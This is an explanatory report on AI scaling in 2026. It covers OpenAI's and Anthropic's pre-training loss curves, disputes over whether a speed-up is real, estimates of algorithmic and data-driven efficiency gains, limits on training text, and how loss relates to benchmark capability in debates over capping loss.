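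Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's released models would reach a loss of 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects new abilities, in about April 2027. At 0.022 a year, they would reach it in the summer of 2029.

Neither slope is very certain. The slow line drops by about 0.07 over the roughly three years before the breakpoint, which is less than the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Without GPT-3.5, the slow line would be nearly flat, and the speed-up would look much larger than sevenfold. The fast line covers only about nine months of releases. Release dates are also an imperfect measure of timing, because a company that shortens the wait between pre-training and release will appear to be improving faster than it is.

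The bend is visible in the measured losses without any fitted curve. The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.008 in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, and by 0.141 in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set is not a serious problem by itself, because OpenAI scored every model on the same text, so an unusually hard sample would raise all the losses together. Only something that favours the 2026 models in particular would produce the bend.

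A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many entries, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text just as well. If o200k needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, the switch would add nearly 0.03 to the loss. The recorded difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is only 0.006, so an uncorrected switch could have hidden a real improvement in 2024. It can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again and went back to shorter tokens.

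Ord's objection to the use of code is more serious. Developers have been training models on a growing share of code, and a model trained on more code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else. Raschka reads the chart as proof that pre-training is not plateauing, but he also names the amount of code in the training mix as a likely source of further gains.

Vladimir Ivanov tested the objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of their base models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result, about how fast models improve at a given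 loss, barely depended on which he used. He concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The largest of these models has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better. That alone would produce a strong correlation, even if some developers had also shifted towards code. Ivanov also found weaker correlations between some individual datasets, and OpenAI's test set is a single codebase. OpenAI could provide a stronger test by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

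The age of the test code could also matter. If it is recent, the newer models have an advantage because they trained on newer programming libraries and conventions. Earlier OpenAI models may even have generated some of it, and such code might be unusually easy for later OpenAI models to predict.

Kaplan points out that developers can also raise a model's measured loss without making it less useful. They normally make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a training run, which lowers the loss. If they shrink the adjustments less, the reported loss will be higher, but the model may be no worse after reinforcement learning. Unfamiliar formatting in the test text also raises the loss. Kaplan is worried about companies facing a limit on loss, but the same choices could affect a comparison of models that one company trained years apart.

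Anthropic also found falling losses, on different code, so a quirk of OpenAI's test set probably doesn't explain the whole fall. But because both companies test on code, Anthropic's figures don't answer the objection about training mixes. The improvement in 2026 is probably real, but its size on other kinds of text is uncertain, and the earlier losses may have been less flat than they look.

### What could have caused it

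The simplest explanation comes from gw (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI released two years of delayed progress at once. Researchers can find better training methods in small experiments at any time, but these methods don't lower the loss of released models until the company pre-trains a new base model. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint.

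According to gw, OpenAI first fixed its pre-training problems and applied the accumulated research, then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, so one would fit in that gap. gw calls this account the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

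Anthropic's released models improved at a steady rate, with no bend like OpenAI's, which supports gw's explanation that OpenAI had a backlog. A backlog would affect only OpenAI's curve, while a new method that had spread through the industry, or a general speed-up from AI-assisted research, should have shown up at both companies. The comparison is not conclusive, because companies keep their best methods secret and OpenAI could have found one that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic's internal models may also turn out to be the start of a similar bend.

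There is some direct evidence that AI helps with research. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher who worked on the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra said the key insight came out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said that an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines such effects across the company. 虎嗅网 reports that it found the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, with task length measured by how long a researcher would take.

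The dates make it hard to credit AI with starting the break. A base model ready in March 2026 must have relied on research from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, when agents were failing at more than three-quarters of these tasks. Agents could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 Astra, but we can't tell from two researchers' anecdotes how much higher its loss would have been without them. Evidence from inside Anthropic has been just as hard to interpret. METR, which had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

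gw's account includes both more compute and better methods, and the loss figures can't separate their effects. More compute is the natural guess for OpenAI, whose new data centres were opening, but it can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心. That is less than half of tmychow's estimate for GPT-4.5.

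A backlog and a lasting acceleration imply different rates of improvement in 2027. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the company was catching up, the rate should drop back towards that average once it has used up the delayed research and spare capacity. If AI systems are now speeding up the research itself, the rate should stay near 0.156 a year or rise further. The internal model, with a loss of 0.732, is about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the fast rate. Companies normally have a better model than their latest release, so this lead is consistent with both explanations.

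### Why the scaling law needs compute on the axis

The two curves show that the loss of the best base models has kept falling at both companies, and that it fell faster at OpenAI in 2026 than in the years when people began to say that scaling was over. They can't confirm the scaling law itself without the compute axis that Raschka asked for. Even if every model lies exactly where the law predicts, a plot of loss against date goes flat when a company stops training larger models and drops when it starts again.

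GPT-4.5 shows how little we can learn from the dates. If tmychow is right that it used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, the two Chinchilla fits imply that its reducible loss should have been 30% to 34% lower than GPT-4's. Its total loss was 0.034 lower. Both can be true only if GPT-4's reducible loss on this code was 0.10 to 0.11, which would put the floor at about 0.80. But the floor must be lower than that, because no model can go below it and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761.

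So at least one of the assumptions is wrong. GPT-4.5 may have improved less than expected for its compute, as the disappointed insiders said in 2024. The Chinchilla exponents come from general text and may not suit code, or later models may have approached a lower floor because they trained on more code. The tokenizer could also explain the mismatch. If o200k saved 3% of tokens and OpenAI did not correct for it, GPT-4.5's real improvement was about 0.06, and the implied floor drops to just below GPT-6.2 Astra's loss.

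The fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is equally hard to convert into compute. With an unchanged recipe and the Chinchilla exponents, it would take 5 to 6 times the compute if the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.3, 12 to 17 times if it were 0.5, and 36 to 60 times if it were 0.6. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the compute behind each point. Even then, testing the scaling law would require several models trained on the same recipe with different amounts of compute, and the models on these curves also differ in their recipes.

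## How much of the gain comes from compute, data and better methods

A model can beat its predecessor because its developer used more compute, chose better text, or found a more efficient way to train. How much each contributed matters for forecasts. If compute produced most of the gains, progress should slow once companies can't afford larger training runs, whereas better methods could keep improving models on the same chips.

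### Shifting the curve

Extra compute moves a developer along the scaling curve, while a better method shifts the whole curve. Under the two Chinchilla fits, a method that needs a third of the compute to reach the same loss cuts reducible loss by 16% to 18% on an unchanged compute budget. Doubling the budget as well raises effective compute sixfold.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) combined efficiency gains and the growth of the largest training runs in one measure, effective compute. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

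Effective compute is a simplification because it assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) point out in *GATE*, a model of the economics of AI automation, that some savings depend on scale, and that methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. A developer who matches last year's best model with a tenth of the compute has not necessarily learned how to build a much better one.

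### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known early estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The 90% interval ran from 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance over the period than better methods did.

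Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into one capability number per model, the same approach as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

C is the model's capability and F is its training compute. The slope, k, is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because models in one family share a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

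That figure depends heavily on k, which the paper estimates from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. The paper also roughly estimates that better methods would have added about 0.30 capability points a year at constant compute, a little over half of the about 0.55 points a year that the best models gained.

But the formula includes only training compute, so if a reasoning model scores higher because it works longer on each question, the improvement shows up as better methods. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so some of the sixfold gain probably came from inference compute.

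In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls the evidence on how fast methods improve "pretty shoddy". He concedes that his 2024 paper wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. None of the published estimates he reviewed fully captures post-training.

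Several estimates are close to three- or fourfold a year, including Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against relying on that agreement, because some of these figures concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can lower the running cost even if training a large model from scratch has become no cheaper.

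### Gains that appear only at scale

The 2024 estimate implies a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind this gain. They took a small modern model, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut compute by less than half. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

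Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. Most did not, but the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers did. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, while Transformers can process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By extending both curves to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that the switch alone reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

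Moving from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's added another factor of 3.7. Together with the switch to the transformer, this made up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady yearly progress in methods may therefore come from that one 2017 architecture, whose advantage grew with compute budgets.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. If developers keep increasing compute, the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer. Researchers could therefore measure rapid progress against the LSTM for years even if no one developed new methods.

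The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve across five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the slope would considerably change the figure of 352. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25%, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. They did not test data selection or reinforcement learning.

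### Better data against better models

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with much of the gain that came from better training text, because they usually attribute to algorithms whatever compute can't explain. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more, such as the adoption of Muon, a new optimiser. He counts the success of reinforcement learning partly as a data gain, since it became practical only once pre-trained models were good enough to solve some of the tasks they practised on.

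In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that separates the effect of better methods from that of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public data set and a published model recipe, which covers the network's design and training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The data sets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

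Researchers trained combinations of recipes and data sets with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, choosing the best split between parameters and tokens for each. Loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

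Using the newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain found by multiplying their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined improvements, which suggests that estimates made by multiplying separate gains are often too high.

The two experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Patel and Han compared two Transformers, GPT-2 and OLMo-2, and optimised the split between parameters and data for both. Their experiment therefore does not measure the gains from switching to Transformers or from improving that split, which make up most of Gundlach's total. Both studies find that other, later changes to model design have saved relatively little compute in small models.

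The largest of Patel and Han's runs used a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Small models may benefit more from careful filtering because they have little spare capacity. At larger scales, strict filtering can leave so little text that developers have to repeat it. Many improvements to model design also keep large runs stable or fit them into memory, which doesn't help small runs. The choice of benchmark matters too. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers and computer code, did worse on OLMES than models trained on OpenWebText, but they might have done better on a programming test.

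The table shows how far the estimates differ and how little they have in common.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language modelling, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, with growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
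| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability of the best models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The lowest figure for language models comes from the experiment that held compute fixed and excluded post-training, and the highest comes from a guess that covers everything. A forecaster who assumes that methods bring tenfold gains each year, and then adds growth in compute, may be counting some of the compute twice.

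### When the text runs out

Most of the data sets Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Selecting better text from a fixed archive must eventually stop helping. A developer who has used all the good text can only repeat it or find a substitute.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. They kept the form of the Chinchilla law but replaced the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number, D′:

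D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of times the developer repeats them after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4 that sets how quickly repetition loses value. The paper applies a similar correction to the number of parameters, because a very large model gains little from a small amount of text.

Training on the same text four times helps a model about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text, so repeating text a few times is almost as good as adding new text. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times as much fresh text, and forty passes to about 15 times as much. However often the developer repeats the text, the benefit can't exceed that of 16.4 times as much fresh text.

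In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of usable public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Their 90% interval was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032 if training runs kept growing.

The date depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, only 6% of that stock. But Patel and Han say that leading developers use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 100 times Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would need about 180 trillion tokens, or 60% of the stock. A developer short of text could train a larger model on fewer tokens, but the model would cost more to run. The shortage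 Sutskever warned of in 2024 is therefore likely to raise costs before it stops progress, although scarce material such as good code may run short sooner.

Synthetic data, text that a model has written or rewritten, is the main substitute. In Moonshot AI's technical report on its model Kimi K2 (2025), training once on each of ten rewritten versions of encyclopedia text gave a score of about 29% on a test of factual questions, compared with about 24% for ten passes over the original. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that, with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text.

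These results show that rewriting can get more out of existing text, but not that a model can keep supplying its successors with new knowledge. Some efficiency gains from synthetic data also come partly from how compute is counted. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and consider its value one of the most important open questions about pre-training.

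### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

The strongest claim for better methods comes from Anthropic. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of that year's Claude releases were under 10^26 FLOP, and some of these had advanced the frontier. McCandlish clarified that the FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong.

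That limit is only about five times outside estimates of the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If methods had improved sixfold a year, effective compute would have grown about 200-fold in three years. Even at threefold a year, it would have grown 27-fold. So for models under the limit, Kaplan's claim is consistent with most of the estimates, but not with the low ends of their ranges.

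"Most" allows exceptions, which may include Anthropic's strongest models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute used by AI companies, reads the statement as covering some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

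Nesov also guesses that methods introduced since then have roughly tripled effective compute, so that a model as good as Fable 5 would now need about 10^26 FLOP. He expects the pre-training run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He bases these numbers on prices, hardware and the published losses, and he had just lowered his estimate for the Opus 4 series because of the announcement. If he is roughly right, Anthropic has used better methods to make strong models with less compute, while still increasing the compute for its best ones.

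The compute of a single run also leaves out what went into preparing it. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5, in which case its own training could have used little compute because Anthropic had already trained a larger model. Kaplan accepts that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 reports him saying that companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

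### Whether methods can improve without more compute

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a freeze on the size of training runs would also slow progress in methods. Developers would lose the extra benefit that existing methods bring at larger scales. They might also overlook new methods that look useless in a small test but would be valuable in a large run.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this matters less for the gains companies measure themselves. He assumes that a company compares its new methods with those from a year or so earlier, not with an LSTM, so compute has grown little in between. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold.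 At the 2025 budget, the new methods would have shown a 2.5-fold gain, so growth in compute inflates the reported figure but doesn't account for most of it. Davidson asks companies to publish the real numbers, which would show whether his example is realistic.

Some evidence supports his view. Epoch AI notes that models kept improving during a recent year in which training compute grew little, and considers better data a more likely reason than inventions that depend on scale. The Claude models under 10^26 FLOP fit the same pattern. But companies were not holding their experimental compute fixed. OpenAI's spending on research compute, for example, grew in 2025. The evidence therefore shows that methods can improve without much larger final training runs, but not that they can improve without more chips.

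How much a fixed supply of chips would slow research depends on how large the experiments need to be. With 10^27 FLOP for research, a company could do 100 million runs of the size Patel and Han used, but only 100 runs of 10^25 FLOP. If small tests reliably identify better data, the company could keep improving its training text for years with the chips it already has. It would have far fewer chances to find a new architecture as important as the Transformer if that architecture's advantage appeared only in large runs.

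## From lower loss to higher capability

Companies try to lower a model's loss because they expect this to make the model more useful. But loss is an average over every token in a text, including commas, while users care whether the model writes a program that runs or gives the right answer. Scores on these tasks can stay nearly flat for several generations of models and then rise quickly, even if the loss falls steadily.

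### Why scores can jump when loss doesn't

Test scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores about 25% and the maximum is 100%. A very weak model stays near the floor even as its loss falls, and a very strong one has little left to gain. Between those extremes, the same reduction in loss can add many points, so a plot of score against the logarithm of compute tends to be S-shaped.

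The rise is steeper for tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single wrong step ruins the result, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then p^50, which is about 0.5% at 90% accuracy per step and about 60% at 99%.

| Accuracy per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
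| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Someone who tested only 200-step tasks would see almost no progress until accuracy per step was close to 99%, even if that accuracy had been improving steadily all along. The relationship between accuracy per step and success is less simple in real tasks, because models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and a model that has misunderstood a task may get many steps wrong at once.

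Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. They disagree about whether the jumps are real. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) summarises both positions. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that apparent jumps can be artefacts of scoring methods with a threshold, such as marking an answer right or wrong. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model acquires some abilities once its pre-training loss falls below a certain level.

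A finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, could help decide between the two explanations. This probability should rise steadily before the jump if the scoring method creates the jump, but should itself jump if the ability appears at a certain loss. A user who needs all 50 steps done correctly experiences a sudden change in both cases, but a forecaster could predict it only in the first.

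Pachocki's observation that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 fits both accounts. One wrong step can invalidate a long proof, so a steady rise in reliability could also have produced the sudden run of solutions.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

Researchers usually forecast a test score in two stages. They fit one curve from training compute to loss, or to the probability of the correct answer, and a second curve from that quantity to the score. Meta did this for Llama 3, with an S-shaped second curve. Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that equal drops in loss cut the average error rate across many tasks by roughly equal proportions. Averaging helps because scores on different tasks jump at different points, so the average changes more smoothly.

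OpenAI had already forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It noted that results on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, left out the middle stage. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and related scores on 12 benchmarks directly to training compute:

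−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve without a break in the underlying trend. Suppose a model scores 1%, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. Its next five scores would be 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The biggest gains come in the middle, even though −log Q halves every time.

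Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why the formula works, but tasks with many steps suggest one reason. The negative logarithm of p^50 is 50 times the negative logarithm of p, so if accuracy on single steps follows the formula, accuracy on a 50-step task does too, with the same α and an A 50 times as large.

When fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method.

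Loss still predicted scores well for models that had already been trained, with an R² above 0.95. The two-stage method does worse because it must first predict the loss, and any error in that prediction grows where the curve from loss to score is steep.

The Apple formula can project further gains in an ability that has already started to improve, but it can't predict when a new ability will first appear. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, because those results were too noisy to fit. The formula also depends on the training text. When they trained models on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, the models did no better than chance on tests of those two subjects. They tested only base models, the largest of which used about 1/2,500 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

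### The best score a budget can buy

People mostly use models after post-training, which varies greatly between developers. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the best score that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should score below, so that a few outliers wouldn't determine the limit. At 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute, the limit is 70% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 42% on GPQA.

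They then checked how long such limits last by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on models from the next, up to March 2025. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the reasoning test MuSR, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

That test is easier to pass than it sounds. An error of two points could mean that twice as many models score above the limit as intended. Across all six benchmarks, a flat limit that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped one. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves, some released as late as March 2026, provide better evidence. The older limits still held for most of these models, except on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

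On those questions, the limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. Post-training seems to improve reasoning much more than knowledge, which would explain why GPT-4.5 easily beat the small reasoning model o3-mini on factual questions but lost to it in mathematics.

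How the benchmarks are scored may exaggerate this contrast. The model can work through a problem in writing before answering on MATH, but not on the four benchmarks with stable limits, where the software checks which listed answer the model gives the highest probability.

Models might also have seen the mathematics questions during training. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME competition did better on it than their scores on a set of MATH problems would predict. They found no clear sign of it, but couldn't rule out a modest effect. Their check can't detect leaks of the MATH questions, which were public before any of these models came out.

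The best post-trained scores rose with compute much more consistently than base-model scores did; some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute. A base model's test results can therefore understate the performance developers will later get from it.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

In principle, a model can have infinite loss on ordinary text and still be extremely capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero.

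Kaplan's comparisons show a large gap in practice. They use AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心, and losses can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
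| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The last of the three Sonnet models scores 10.5 points higher than the first, and o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. Pre-training loss can't explain these gains, so they must come from post-training and inference compute.

GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for ranking models by loss, because it has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he objects to using it alone as a limit.

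The table also contains evidence that lower loss helps. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, although some of that may come from newer post-training. But o1 improved on GPT-4o by more than 10 points with no improvement in loss. This fits Epoch AI's rough estimate that reasoning methods cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of ten.

Anthropic's tests may weaken these comparisons. AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the notes page *Epoch AI*. The results are similar for o1 and o3, the two models whose public scores are easiest to check. Epoch AI gives them 142.7 and 147.1. Anthropic also tests Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which makes comparisons between the companies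 less fair but matters little for comparisons within each company.

Loss and capability are also only loosely connected in Anthropic's 2026 models. Fable 5.1 has a loss of 0.248 and an AECI of 174.6. The internal model from August has a much lower loss, 0.238, but its AECI is only 1.2 points higher. Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points above that internal model with a loss only 0.001 lower. The internal model may have had less post-training when Anthropic tested it.

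A forecaster can't convert loss into points on a capability index at a fixed rate. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but it
came with a gain of only 27, to an AECI of 176.4, and some of that must have come from better post-training. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain also found that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up less in 2026 than the fall in OpenAI's loss did.

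Part of the mismatch may come from the index itself. The size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so 10 points near the bottom of the scale may not equal 10 near the top. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Another possible reason, which Ord raised, is that newer models train on more code. Neither problem affects which of GPT-4.5 and o3 ranks higher.

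### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress would have happened without better base models. For his 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted a linear formula that predicts each model's score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index from the loss of its base model and the release date of the finished model. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

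At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that if the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

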